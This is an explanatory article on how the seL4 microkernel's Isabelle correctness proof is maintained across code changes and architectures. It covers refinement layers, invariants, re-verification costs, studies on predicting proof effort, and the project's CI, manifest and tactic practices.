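# Maintaining and porting the seL4 correctness proof across kernel changes and processor architectures

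## What is the seL4 proof, and why does changing the kernel break it?

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where a mistake can damage anything else on the machine. It is a microkernel, so device drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. What remains inside is a short list of mechanisms, mainly threads, address spaces, message passing and capabilities (tokens that give a program particular rights over a particular object). According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the kernel now runs in mass-produced electric cars and in national security systems.

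In 2009 a team at the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales finished a proof of seL4's functional correctness, meaning that its C code behaves only as its specification allows. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote that they believed this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel. The team used a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL. A person writes a script of proof steps, and the program checks each step against the rules of higher-order logic and rejects the script if one fails. In an unfinished proof, the word "sorry" marks a place where an argument is still missing. The team removed the last "sorry" on 29 July 2009, and the seL4 Foundation celebrates that date each year.

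The specifications and proofs are in a public repository called l4v. Developers have kept changing the kernel, and a proof about an earlier version does not cover the changed code.

### The three layers

The top layer is the abstract specification, a formal description of what each kernel operation does. It specifies exactly what a user program can observe, down to the binary encoding of arguments, but not how the kernel produces that behavior. In the 2009 version, the scheduler was only a few lines long. It collected all runnable threads and switched to any one of them, regardless of priority, or switched to the idle thread.

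The design specification, which Klein and colleagues called the executable specification, describes how the kernel does its work. The team first wrote the kernel in Haskell, a functional programming language, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. At this level, the scheduler searches a set of queues, one per priority, from the highest down, and takes the first runnable thread. The tree that records which capability came from which is represented as a doubly linked list.

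The C code is the bottom layer. Programmers wrote it by hand from the Haskell model so that the kernel would run fast, and it uses packed bitfields and raw pointers where the design specification uses plain records. Another tool, the C parser, reads the code into Isabelle and gives every statement a formal meaning.

Neighbouring layers are related by refinement, which means that the more abstract program allows every behaviour of the more detailed one. Suppose thread A has priority 5, thread B has priority 9, and both are runnable. The abstract scheduler may run A, B or the idle thread. The design specification can only run B, which has the higher priority. Refinement holds because the abstract scheduler allows B, even though the kernel never picks A. Refinement would fail if the detailed scheduler could pick a blocked thread, because the abstract scheduler does not allow that.

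For whole programs, the proof uses a relation R between detailed states s and abstract states σ. Whenever R(s, σ) holds and the detailed program can step from s to s′, the abstract program must be able to step from σ to some σ′ such that R(s′, σ′) holds. If the two programs start in related states and every kind of step meets this condition, every run of the detailed program, however long, stays within what the abstract program allows.

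l4v has one such proof for each gap between layers. Refine links the abstract to the design specification, and CRefine links the design specification to the C code. Refinement carries over from link to link, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

The step-by-step comparison works only if the kernel's data already satisfies certain properties, called invariants, which every kernel operation must preserve. For example, switching to the thread at the head of a queue is safe only if the pointer there leads to a real thread control block, the kernel's record of a thread. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants. Some are simple: no object sits at address 0, no two objects overlap, and the idle thread is always in the idle state. Others relate distant parts of memory. For instance, if a reply capability to a thread exists anywhere, that thread must be waiting for a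 reply.

Around 80% of the properties in the 2009 proof were about preserving invariants. Proving an invariant about one list requires showing that no other pointer operation in the kernel destroys the list. l4v has a separate proof of the abstract specification's invariants. Refine builds on that proof and, according to seL4's *Design Spec Refinement Proof*, interweaves the proof of a further invariant for the design specification. In 2009 CRefine needed no invariant proofs on the C code itself, because the layer above supplied the invariants.

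### What the theorem covers

Between any entry to the kernel and the next exit, the C code does only what the abstract specification allows, even though user programs in the model can do anything, including act maliciously. The kernel therefore never dereferences a null pointer or overruns a buffer. The team also proved that every kernel call terminates. The proof cannot show whether the specification describes the kernel that people wanted.

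seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the theorem's current assumptions. The theorem assumes that the hardware works and that the assembly code, about 340 lines on Arm, is correct, including its handling of the caches and of the TLB (the processor's store of recent address translations). It also assumes that the boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a sound starting state, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The kernel's own use of virtual memory is partly proved and partly assumed. The team proved the conditions they thought necessary, but nothing in Isabelle guarantees that those conditions are complete.

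The proof also assumes that the compiler is correct, unless someone runs a separate tool chain to check the compiled binary against the C code. seL4's caveats file lists this option for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V.

The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in the boot code, which the proof assumes is correct, and in the proof's assumptions about hardware and compilers. They have also found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore one.

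Not all seL4 code is verified. seL4 builds for many architectures (processor families and modes) and platforms (particular boards or chips), with a range of kernel options. A configuration is one choice of architecture, platform and options. The C preprocessor includes or omits source code depending on the configuration, so the program that Isabelle reads can differ between configurations. seL4's *Verified Configurations* names this preprocessed source as the basis for verification. In effect, each verified configuration has its own theorem, and other configurations have none. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warned users that downloading seL4 is not the same as having a verified kernel.

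The caveats file gives these limits for the functional correctness proof:

| Architecture | Platforms | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Sabre Lite, i.MX8MM-EVK; in hypervisor mode TK1, Exynos5 | Includes the fast path, an optimised route for common messages |
| 64-bit Arm | TX2, ZynqMP, Raspberry Pi 4 | Hypervisor mode only; includes the fast path |
| RISC-V 64-bit | HiFive | No fast path |
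| x86-64 | Standard PC | No hardware virtualisation; no fast path |

Even a small configuration change can produce a kernel that the proof doesn't cover. The proof for the Sabre Lite board is for a kernel without floating-point support, so it no longer applies if someone switches that support on, even though the i.MX8MM-EVK, also a 32-bit Arm configuration, has a proof that includes floating point. All of these proofs are for a single core. The mixed-criticality configuration (MCS), which treats processor time as a controlled resource, has a proof down to the design specification but not yet to the C code. Heiser expects the C code proof to be complete in 2027.

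In 2009 the seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof, which covered 7,500 of them, was 200,000 lines long. By 2015 the proof had reached around 500,000 lines, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the original work. Heiser puts the present kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines and the proof at well over a million. Since 2009 the code has grown by less than half, while the proof has grown at least fivefold as new features and proofs were added.

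### How a change breaks the proof

The mildest kind of break is in the proof script. A proof about a C function works through the code piece by piece, so when a developer rearranges the pieces, the proof's steps no longer match the code, even if the function behaves exactly as before.

Other changes alter what the kernel does. A new system call has to be added to the abstract specification, the Haskell program and the C code, and the lemmas about system calls have to be extended to cover it. Proving the C code can also require changes to the specifications. Klein and colleagues made 34 such changes because the implementation had restrictions that should be visible to users in the specifications, such as a maximum size for address space identifiers. When a definition changes, Isabelle has to recheck every lemma that depends on it. Many will still pass without changes, but those that fail can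 be in parts of the proof far from the edit.

The worst case is a change that makes an invariant false or requires a new one. Klein and colleagues faced this when they added reply capabilities after completing the first version of Refine. When one program calls another, the kernel now creates a capability that lets the receiver reply once, and deletes it immediately after use. Previously, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under tight constraints, because both operations are safe only if many preconditions hold. The team now had to prove those preconditions along many new code paths. Some did not hold there, so the team had to write special-case proofs or change an invariant and prove it again for the whole kernel. The change touched less than 5% of the code and took about a person-year to re-verify.

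Memory reuse shows how a change to one part of the kernel can make another part unsafe. Before the kernel reuses a block of memory, nothing may still refer to anything inside it. seL4 checks this with a quick pointer comparison that tests whether the capability for the block has any descendants. This test is enough only because of several invariants: every object in use has at least one capability, every capability to an object inside the block descends from the block's own capability, and whenever one object refers to another, the second holds enough information to find the first. Suppose a developer edits the code that creates capabilities so that one descendant goes unrecorded. The deletion code is now unsafe, even though it is unchanged. Its own proof still passes because it assumes the invariants, but the proof that the edited code preserves them fails.

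### One added variable

A discussion on the seL4 forum, *L4v CRefine Failures Caused by Kernel Code Modifications*, contains a script failure with no change of behaviour at all. A developer was trying to bring the kernel into line with MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-related software. One of its rules is that a function should have a single exit, at the end. The function `invokeTCB_ReadRegisters`, which reads a thread's registers, had two. The developer introduced a variable, `ret`, to hold the result until the end. In outline:

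```
Before
    if e is an error: return e
    if call is set: ...
    ...
    return "no error"

After
    if e is an error: store e in ret
    if call is set and e is not an error: ...
    if e is not an error: ...
    return ret
```

Here `e` is the result of an earlier step. The old version exits the function immediately on an error, while the new version stores the error and continues, checking `e` to determine whether later blocks should run. The developer disassembled both kernels and found identical assembly code, but CRefine still failed at line 2024 of `Tcb_C.thy`, in the lemma `invokeTCB_ReadRegisters_ccorres`.

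The suffix `ccorres` stands for correspondence between a function in the design specification and a function in C. To prove such a lemma, the proof engineer works through both functions together. The proof script for an older 32-bit Arm version of this lemma is more than two hundred lines long. One command splits an `if` into its cases, another steps over an assignment, and another pairs a C function call with its counterpart in the design specification and applies the lemma already proved about that pair. The C code copies the registers in several loops where the design specification has a single operation over a list, so the engineer had to split the list into parts and match each part to a loop. The script refers to the C loop counter `i` by name. It also handles one loop by proving that the loop never runs, which is true only for that configuration's number of registers.

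The revised function does not fit a script of this kind. In the old code, the function has already returned on an error by the time control passes the first `if`, so the rest of the proof can ignore that case. In the new code, execution continues whether or not an error occurred, so the proof has to track the error through the values of `e` and `ret` across every later statement until `return ret`. The old script has no steps for this. The condition on `call` is also longer, and the code after it sits inside a new `if`. The developer had similarly guessed that the assignments to `ret` created internal states that the original proof did not handle.

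A maintainer from Proofcraft, a company that takes on seL4 verification work, replied that there was probably no way to write this change without breaking the proof. The proof contains a precise argument for why the current control flow is correct, so a different control flow needs a different argument. The developer could learn to update the proof, hire someone who already knew seL4 verification well, or contract the work out. Keeping a private variant would not have solved the problem, because under the seL4 Foundation's trademark rules its owner could not call it seL4.

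The maintainer also doubted that the rule was worth following here. A correctness proof is already much stronger evidence of safety than a coding standard, and the extra variable made the control flow harder to read. The maintainer was open to small, harmless changes in the main code base if someone paid for the proof work. The total cost could be large, because an automated check had found roughly 4,000 violations of "required" MISRA rules and another 3,000 of "advisory" rules, which include the single-exit rule.

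The developer reasonably asked why the maintainers couldn't skip the proof and accept the unchanged binary as evidence, since the binary is what the machine runs. The maintainer agreed that the two programs behaved the same, and took this as a good sign that someone could repair the proof, as long as the new code stayed within the subset of C that the verification supports. But the argument can't replace the repair for long, because it depends on the old source, which still has a valid proof, compiling to the same binary as the new source. After the next change to the kernel there is another binary to match, and the compiler may order the branches differently for the two sources. If it does, the binaries no longer match and the proof still needs repair. The maintainers had nevertheless discussed comparing binaries to help assess proposed changes.

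The theorem about the revised function was therefore very probably true, and only its proof was broken. Sometimes the theorem itself is false. On Arm, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF to signal that no interrupt is active, but Klein and colleagues found one place where the C code compared the result with NULL instead. This made the refinement statement false, so it could not be proved until someone corrected the code.

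In Isabelle, the two situations can look alike at first because both leave a failed step and an unproved goal, so a person has to find out which it is. The original verification of the C code uncovered 144 defects and led to another 54 code changes made only to simplify the proof. Those figures come from previously unverified code, so they are a poor guide to how likely each situation is after an edit to verified code. Sometimes a developer has changed the kernel's behaviour on purpose. The old theorem is then false for the new code, but the code is as intended, so the specification has to be corrected.

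## What does it cost to re-verify a changed kernel?

The first proof took Klein and colleagues about 20 person-years. About nine went into proof libraries, tools and automation that other projects could reuse. The other 11 were specific to seL4, with eight spent on Refine and three on CRefine. The kernel itself took only 30 person-months to write. That includes the abstract specification, the Haskell program and the C code, along with design, documentation and testing.

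Several versions of these figures circulate. Trustworthy Systems gives a total of about 25 person-years for design, documentation, implementation and verification. A 2012 article claimed that building a system this way costs 25 times as much as building one with no verification or testing. Toby Murray (2015), who worked on the proofs, suggested on the seL4 mailing list that this number might come from comparing seL4 with a kernel like MINIX, a small teaching system. One person might write such a kernel in about a year, and the total for seL4 was usually quoted at the time as 25 person-years. Murray thought the comparison meaningless because software without any quality assurance is a different product. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, instead compared seL4 with good-quality engineering of embedded software and put the extra cost at a factor of about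 five.

The 11 person-years are the better baseline for the effort of re-verifying a change, since nobody has to build the tools again. In the blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser complains that people also misquote the size of the proof. The usual figure of 200,000 lines includes tool-generated proofs. People wrote about 165,000 lines by hand, or about 15,000 lines per person-year.

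Klein and colleagues spent about 80% of their work on Refine establishing invariants. This took roughly 6.4 person-years, more than half of the 11-person-year effort. Refine also led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the design specification, about half of which fixed bugs in the algorithms or the design. A team that adds a new feature to a verified kernel should expect to make some changes like these, because the feature's design has never been through a proof.

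### Four kinds of change

The kernel changed several times during the original project, so Klein and colleagues could also report on re-verification, though they warned that they could not precisely quantify the effort it took.

Local, low-level changes, typically optimisations that did not change the kernel's observable behaviour, required the least proof work. The team made such changes repeatedly, and the work was always small and roughly proportional to the size of the change.

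New features that had little to do with existing ones took somewhat more work. For example, the team added a system call that performs a fixed, short sequence of existing calls as a single step. Designing and writing it took a day, and adjusting the proof took less than a week.

A large feature that interacts with the rest of the kernel takes far more work to verify. The first version of seL4 had no interrupts, a single address space and a simplified page table (the structure that maps a program's addresses to physical memory). For the final version, the team added interrupts, multiple address spaces and real Arm page tables. The existing invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new code required many new invariants, and the team had to prove that every kernel operation, old or new, preserved them.

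The fourth kind is a fundamental change to an existing feature, and the example is the reply capabilities described earlier.

| Change | Kernel code affected | Time to design and write | Re-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local optimisation | Small | Not given | Low, roughly proportional to the change |
| System call combining existing calls | Not given | 1 day | Under 1 person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables, address spaces | 12% of the Haskell modified, another 37% added | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years, about 32% of the earlier verification time |
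| Reply capabilities | Under 5% | Not given | About 1 person-year, 17% of the original proof effort |

The last two rows show that the amount of changed code is a poor predictor of re-verification effort. Adding interrupts and address spaces affected code equal to about half of the existing Haskell program and took up to two person-years. Reply capabilities affected at most a tenth as much code but still took one person-year. Relative to the amount of code affected, they took at least roughly five times as much effort to re-verify.

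One person-year is 17% of about six person-years, so the 17% figure cannot be a share of the full 11. The baseline was presumably the effort spent up to that point. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* later gave 17% as the share of the proof that had to be reworked, which is different from the share of effort.

### Why a small edit can be expensive

The invariant proof is roughly like a grid, with a row for each invariant and a column for each kernel operation. Each cell is an argument that one operation preserves one invariant. With 150 invariants and, say, 40 operations, there are 6,000 cells. Many are easy because the operation never touches the data the invariant describes.

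The number of edited lines is a poor guide to how many new arguments the proof needs. A local optimisation affects only some of the arguments that one operation preserves the invariants. A new system call needs an argument for each invariant, but if the call only combines existing operations, most of those arguments already exist. A new invariant has to be checked against all 40 operations, even though their code hasn't changed. Reply capabilities changed both code paths and invariants, so the changed operations had to be re-examined, and so did every operation against the changed invariants.

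In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser considers the ratio of proof lines to code lines, which papers often use to compare verified systems, meaningless. He gives the example of a function that sorts a list, whose proof gets longer with each of three increasingly strong specifications even though the code stays the same. The first requires only that the output be in order and have the right length, so a function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. The second also requires every number in the output to come from the input, but it would still accept [0, 0, 1] as the sorted version of [1, 0, 1]. The third is complete because it also requires each number to occur equally often in both lists.

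### Changes after 2009

After completing the original proof, the team began recording the effort spent on some activities each week. Small local optimisations took about a day to write, and one person could verify them in two or three days. Sometimes the proof saved work. In one case, an engineer used the invariants to cut an optimisation from about 20 lines of code to one.

One experienced engineer verified the fast path in five person-months of work, spread part-time over seven months. This included extending the proof framework. The fast path was a substantial piece of code, but it mostly affected the CRefine part of the proof, because it changed how the C code worked and not what the kernel did.

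A redesign of the scheduler took nine person-months, even though it consisted of small edits. In the old design, a thread that stopped to wait for a message stayed in the queue of threads ready to run, on the assumption that it would soon be ready again. The scheduler removed such threads when it next looked for one to run. In the worst case, it had to remove every thread in the system before it could continue, which is bad for a real-time system. The new design keeps waiting threads out of the queue. This change affected almost every place where the kernel deals with the scheduler, broke a few existing invariants, and required a new kernel-wide invariant that every thread in the ready queue can run.

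The most striking case involved almost no change to the C code. The team wanted to prove confidentiality, meaning that one part of a system cannot learn another part's secrets through the kernel. An abstract specification that leaves choices open can't guarantee this. If it allows the kernel to run either of two threads, C code that chooses between them by looking at a secret is still a correct refinement. The team therefore removed the choices that user programs could observe and repaired the correctness proofs to fit the new specification. This took 18.5 person-months, more than reply capabilities had, though an estimate based on changed lines of C would have been close to zero.

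*Provably Trustworthy Systems* reports that the proof had grown to more than 600,000 lines by 2017 and that the team was continually updating it for new features and hardware. By then they had maintained the proof for over twice as long as they had spent developing it. The paper says little about the effort individual changes required. It returns to the reply capabilities and adds only that other changes had been relatively isolated and less dramatic.

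### Attempts to predict the cost

A customer who wants a new feature in a verified kernel will ask how much the proof will cost and how long it will take. Between 2012 and 2015, the seL4 researchers used their project's history to look for measures that might help estimate both early.

They began by comparing the sizes of the parts of the specifications and C code that each seL4 system call uses. The sizes rose together almost linearly, with a correlation of 0.95 between the design specification and the C code, and 0.92 between the abstract specification and the C code. Function points, a standard industry measure of software size based on what users require, had a correlation of only 0.19 with the size of the C code. The size of a formal specification is therefore a much better guide to code size than function points are, although someone has to write the specification first.

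*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared proof size with effort in nine projects connected with the seL4 verification. It found strong linear relationships between person-weeks and lines of proof, both for whole projects and for individuals. According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, which describes the comparison in more detail, final size accounted for 91% of the variation in total effort across six proofs and three specifications. For 24 individual contributions, the total number of lines changed in the repository accounted for 93%. The two fitted lines had significantly different slopes, so there is no single rate for converting lines into person-weeks.

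The totals from 2009 fit this fairly well. Refine had 110,000 lines and took eight person-years, or about 14,000 lines per person-year. CRefine had 55,000 lines and took three person-years, or about 18,000 lines per person-year. But this helps project managers only if they know the length of the proof, and they normally don't until the proof is finished.

Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) therefore looked for a predictor of proof length. They studied 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. Four groups of lemmas came from seL4: the abstract invariants, Refine and two security proofs. Two more came from a public archive of Isabelle proofs, one about a Java-like language and the other about a program for solving logic problems. For each lemma, they counted the unique definitions in its statement and the total number of lines needed to prove it.

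In all six groups, proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size. The fitted curve accounted for 94% of the variation among the abstract invariants, 80% in Refine and 69% in the Java proofs.

Suppose a lemma's statement involves 200 definitions and its proof takes 3,000 lines. At 15,000 lines per person-year, that is about ten weeks of work. If the relation is exactly quadratic, then:

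- With 220 definitions, the proof takes 3,000 × (220/200)², or 3,630 lines. A statement 10% larger needs a proof 21% longer.
- With 400 definitions, it takes 12,000 lines, or about 42 weeks.
- A lemma with only 50 definitions needs about 190 lines. Adding 20 definitions to it adds 180 lines, whereas adding 20 to the lemma with 200 adds 630.

On this model, the same feature takes more effort to verify in a larger kernel, because there is more for it to interact with. Dividing the system into independent parts would help. Four lemmas with 50 definitions each need 750 lines in total, a quarter of the lines needed for the single lemma with 200 definitions. Heiser works through this argument but doubts that dividing seL4 would make it much easier to verify. Almost everything in a microkernel is connected to everything else, because the designers have already moved out whatever was easy to separate.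 The calculation also leaves out the effort of proving that the parts work together.

The quadratic relation has a serious weakness as a forecasting tool, because the good fits depend on an adjusted count that can be made only after the proof is finished. The adjusted count leaves out any definition the proof never used. Without this adjustment, the correlation was usually much weaker, because engineers often state lemmas in more detail than necessary. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* argues that an engineer who knows the subject could strike out the irrelevant definitions in advance, which seems plausible, but the paper's results do not test it. The slope of the curve also differs from project to project. A later check of about 200 articles in the same public archive found a good quadratic fit in only about 50, although software verification was well represented among the best fits.

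Heiser concludes that the length of a proof should grow with the square of the size of the whole specification, which goes beyond the data. Matichuk and colleagues measured the size of lemma statements, and *Provably Trustworthy Systems* notes that nobody had yet shown that this measure tracks the size of a specification.

A more basic problem for a kernel that already has a proof is that all these studies compare finished statements with finished proofs, which reveals little about the work of turning an old proof into a new one. In the example with 220 definitions, the new proof is 630 lines longer than the old one. The engineer might only have to add those lines, or might have to replace most of the original 3,000. A model based on definition counts would do even worse on the single-exit edit to `invokeTCB_ReadRegisters`, because the count would give no reason to expect any extra work.

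*Provably Trustworthy Systems* suggests a measure, still only a proposal in 2017, that might suit maintenance better. It would count how many lemmas mention a function, or how many proofs unfold a definition, and add up these counts for everything a change touches. This would have distinguished the reply capabilities change from a local optimisation of the same length.

Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting re-proof effort "a bit of a black art" on the seL4 mailing list. Klein wrote that many cases were easy to judge, but that a change to something central could invalidate a lot of the proof.

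### Does the cost discourage change?

In *From L3 to seL4*, Elphinstone and Heiser (2013) reviewed 20 years of L4 microkernels, the family to which seL4 belongs. They raised the objection that verification strongly discourages changes to the kernel. If every improvement requires an uncertain amount of proof work, developers may decide against useful improvements.

seL4 itself provided evidence for this. Around that time, the verified kernel took 227 processor cycles to deliver a short message, while the team's best unverified version took 188, or 17% fewer. The faster version could in principle be verified. But its gains came from many small optimisations, some of them specific to one generation of processor, and the team did not think all of them would be worth the proof work.

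The team made a larger sacrifice in how quickly the kernel responds to interrupts. seL4 ignores interrupts while it is running, except at a few chosen points in long operations. On the team's test board, the safe estimate for the longest delay was 481 microseconds, about ten times what seemed achievable. Reducing it would have required more points at which the kernel could stop partway through an operation. At each one, the data must be in a state from which the kernel can safely continue, which requires extra invariants. The team expected most of these to be hard and time-consuming to prove, so it accepted the longer delay.

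Klein was replying to a user who had asked whether the proof was sustainable and how much code could change before the proof fell behind. Klein answered that it did not look like a problem so far. The team had been updating and extending the proofs since 2009, and although the work was significant, they thought they could keep it up. Most changes added features, simplified the kernel's interface or improved performance. Developers often tried out a feature without verifying it, and some of these experiments stayed on a separate branch for a long time while others were merged straight away. Anyone who wanted a verified feature or port that was not already planned had to provide enough funding to make it worthwhile.

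This answers the charge that the kernel cannot change, but the objection still partly holds. Klein also wrote that the team tried to pick changes compatible with the way seL4 works. That is sensible, but it means the recorded effort comes from changes that someone had already judged manageable. The figures leave out changes that nobody attempted because the proof looked like too much work. Re-verification can also cause delays, as with the unfinished C proof for MCS.

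Klein and colleagues pointed out in 2009 that verification removes a frequent reason to change code, the need to fix implementation bugs. Klein repeated this in 2015, and the record described earlier, with no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009, supports it. That record is not very surprising, because such a defect would point to a mistake in the proof's assumptions or tools, but it is useful evidence that these have held up in practice. If users want behaviour that differs from the specification, however, that change requires proof work like any other.

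The fast path better illustrates the benefit of re-verification. The team measured it at 224 cycles per message before it was verified. The proof then uncovered a small number of defects in unusual cases, which would otherwise have stayed in the kernel. Fixing them required extra checks that slowed the fast path to 259 cycles. Further optimisation brought the verified version down to 227 cycles, three more than the original.

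Nobody seems to have estimated how much work the absence of bug fixes has saved, so it is hard to compare that saving with the effort of maintaining the proof. For routine kernel changes, the person-month counts of that effort stop in 2014, and there appears to be no newer series. *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, Trustworthy Systems' page for its research on the subject, lists no news after June 2015. Since then the proof has grown a great deal, which should mean more work for central changes, while better tools and more experience should mean less for many others. It is unclear from the old figures which effect is larger, and they predate any use of AI agents for the work.

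## Which working practices and tools keep the proof in step with the code?

According to *Pull Requests*, seL4's guide to contributing through GitHub, a kernel change can enter the main branch only if someone has updated the proof to match it or the change doesn't affect the proof. Developers can propose code without any proof work, and others can review it, but it stays out of the main branch until the proof is ready.

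### From proposal to merge

Under seL4's *Contributing to kernel code*, a developer who wants to add a feature to the kernel first raises the idea on a public channel, before writing any code, and then writes a Request for Comment describing the design. The discussion covers the feature's effect on performance, on every port of the kernel and on verification.

A smaller change can go straight to a pull request, which asks the maintainers to merge a set of edits. The author has to explain why the change is necessary, for example because it fixes a bug. Tidying the style is not a sufficient reason on its own.

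A pull request from November 2020 made the kernel read a processor core's identifier in Arm's interrupt controller from hardware registers instead of guessing it. The change compiled but failed a check named "preprocess", and the contributor couldn't see what was wrong. Klein explained on the seL4 mailing list that the check only shows whether a change alters a verified configuration and so might need proof work.

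The check runs the C preprocessor on the kernel for each verified configuration and looks for differences from the existing source. According to seL4's *ci actions*, it compares syntax trees, which record a program's structure, so a change in spacing should not matter. If a developer edits code that the preprocessor includes only in multicore kernels, the trees match and the check passes, because every verified configuration has a single core and the preprocessor drops that code. The proof still holds because Isabelle would read the same program as before.

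A failed check is much less informative. Klein wrote that the proof still works after many small changes that the check flags. In November 2024, a newcomer on the mailing list made the check fail just by changing compile options in a build file.

A reviewer then runs the existing proofs on the new code by adding the label `proof-test` to the pull request. In 2020 this was not possible, because GitHub's own machines had too little memory for the proofs. Klein looked at the interrupt controller change, thought it would be fine, and started a proof run for the contributor.

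If the proofs fail, the contributor can repair them in a second pull request to l4v or ask the verification team for help. For a bigger job, the contributor talks to the seL4 Foundation about finding money or volunteers. In the kernel pull request, the contributor has to link to the proof update or state where or how the verification is taking place. A line beginning "Test with:" in the description identifies the other pull request, so that the automatic checks test the new kernel and the new proof together.

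A developer also cannot add a function to the verified code without either a proof or an explicit assumption about its behaviour. Isabelle reads the kernel's entry points and every function they call, and the top-level proof fails if any of these functions has neither.

Other checks test whether the code stays within the subset of C that the C parser accepts, and run the kernel's test suite on simulators. Reviewers can also request runs on real boards. Every pull request needs at least one approving review, and a non-trivial one should usually have two. Committers, who have the right to merge, can approve exceptions to the required tests.

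### Which proof goes with which kernel

The kernel and its proofs are in separate repositories, each with its own history. Anyone who downloads the newest version of both may get a pair that nobody has checked together. The project therefore keeps manifests, small files that list which revision of each repository to use. seL4's *verification manifest* describes three kinds:

| Manifest | What it points to | How it changes |
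|---|---|---|
| `default.xml` | The latest exact revisions of kernel and proofs that passed together | Automatically, after a successful proof run |
| `devel.xml` | One exact kernel revision, and usually the current branches of the proof repositories | Automatically if the proofs cannot see the kernel change; otherwise by hand or with a script |
| `12.0.0.xml` and similar | The revisions for one official release | Fixed for that release |

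When a kernel change passes the preprocess check, an automatic job updates `devel.xml` to the new kernel revision after the merge. When a change needs a new proof, a proof engineer updates `devel.xml` along with the proof. That starts a full proof run, and if it succeeds, another job copies the working combination into `default.xml`. The MCS proofs, which are on a separate branch of l4v, have their own pair of files, according to seL4's *Manifest repository*.

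The main branches can still be out of step for a while, since a change may need merges in several repositories. *The seL4 GitHub Test Suite* (Klein, 2022) says that each repository must always work on its own, but the collection may break temporarily, as long as the developers find out and fix it quickly. A check called ProofSync turns red when the newest kernel needs a proof update that nobody has yet supplied.

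### Running the proofs

Each proof run gets its own rented server, with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. In 2022, five of these servers ran in parallel and a full build took three to four hours on each, so checking everything once used 15 to 20 machine-hours. The total is this high partly because even the proofs shared by all architectures must pass separately on each, as Brecknell (2020) pointed out in *Adapting to demand*. The system stores earlier results to avoid repeating work.

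The runs start automatically whenever someone opens a pull request against l4v's main development branches, merges into the branches used for deployment, or changes the manifest. If a run on a merge succeeds, the system also starts the tools that compare the compiled binary with the C code.

Practice in early 2015 was more informal. Only one configuration was verified, for a board with an ARMv6 processor. The kernel and verification teams picked the next feature together, usually from an experimental branch, and isolated it on its own small branch. The verification team proved it there, then merged the proof into l4v and the code into the main branch. Occasionally a feature went directly into the main branch and was proved afterwards. Small updates took between a day and a few weeks, often as side work, and only a few large features went through each year. A developer could check whether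 an edit touched verified code by building the kernel and seeing whether the preprocessed file had changed.

`default.xml` and the test on the preprocessed file are therefore both old. The automation and the strict order of events are newer. Klein and Kolanski (2021) gave the reason for them in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*: changes often come from people outside the verification team, and many are for platforms that have no proof. Such changes should not affect the proofs but sometimes do, and contributors need a way to find out.

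### Upgrading Isabelle

The proof can also break when the kernel hasn't changed. A new version of Isabelle may have a better simplifier, the component that rewrites a goal into a simpler form. If the simplifier solves a goal it used to leave open, or leaves a goal in a different form, the next line of an old proof script may no longer apply.

*Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs* (Bourke, Daum and colleagues, 2012) compared how two large projects handled new versions of Isabelle, the proof assistant they both used. The projects were L4.verified, which produced the seL4 proof, and Verisoft, a German project to verify a whole computer system, whose three largest releases held about 500,000 lines of Isabelle. Isabelle had one or two releases a year, so a four-year project could face four to eight upgrades. The seL4 team upgraded about once a year. Verisoft stayed on the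 2005 version and set aside money to copy important new features back into it. Bourke and colleagues thought that staying on one version works for a project with a definite end, but that a proof with a long maintenance phase should keep upgrading.

The seL4 proofs have continued to move to newer versions of Isabelle. Early seL4 instructions specified Isabelle2013-2 and came with a copy of it. According to the project's documentation, each release manifest now records which Isabelle version can check that release's proofs. Some upgrade work is mechanical. The file history of seL4's *C Refinement Proof* includes a June 2019 edit that used an Isabelle command to modernise how theory files across the repository quote text. But repairing a proof script whose goals have changed form usually takes a person who can work out what the old step was for.

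### wp and crunch

Much of that repair is easier if the proof script contains few steps. The most basic labour-saving tool in l4v is `wp`, short for weakest precondition. It works on statements of the form {P} f {Q}, which mean that if P holds before the function f runs, Q holds afterwards. Given f and Q, `wp` works backwards through f to calculate what must hold at the start.

Suppose a function does two things:

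```
set_state t Running
set_current t
```

The engineer wants to prove that the current thread is running after this code executes. The second line makes thread t the current thread, so t must already be running before that line. The first line makes t run, so the only precondition is that t exists. The proof script can be little more than `apply wp` and a tidying step.

Suppose a developer swaps the two lines. The requirement before `set_state t Running`, which now comes last, is that the current thread either is t or is already running. This is trivially true before `set_current t`. The same script can still work because it doesn't specify the order of the lines. If a developer inserts a call to a third function between them, `wp` carries the requirement across the call as long as it has a lemma showing that the function doesn't change thread states or the current thread.

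Producing such lemmas is the job of `crunch`, which fills in routine cells in the grid of invariants and operations described earlier. According to a comment in the source code by Data61 (2020), the Australian research group that then maintained the proofs, an engineer gives `crunch` a function and a property, and it tries to prove that the function preserves the property. It does the same for the functions called along the way. A newer form, `crunches`, takes several functions and several properties at once:

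```
crunches suspend, restart
  for idle[wp]: valid_idle
```

`valid_idle` is an invariant about the idle thread. The function `suspend`, which stops a thread, first cancels any message the thread is waiting for and then changes the thread's state. `crunch` follows these calls down to functions that already have a lemma about `valid_idle`, then proves the missing lemmas on the way back up. If a lower function preserves the invariant only under some condition X, the lemma for `suspend` gets X as an additional precondition. The tag `[wp]` makes all the new lemmas available to `wp`.

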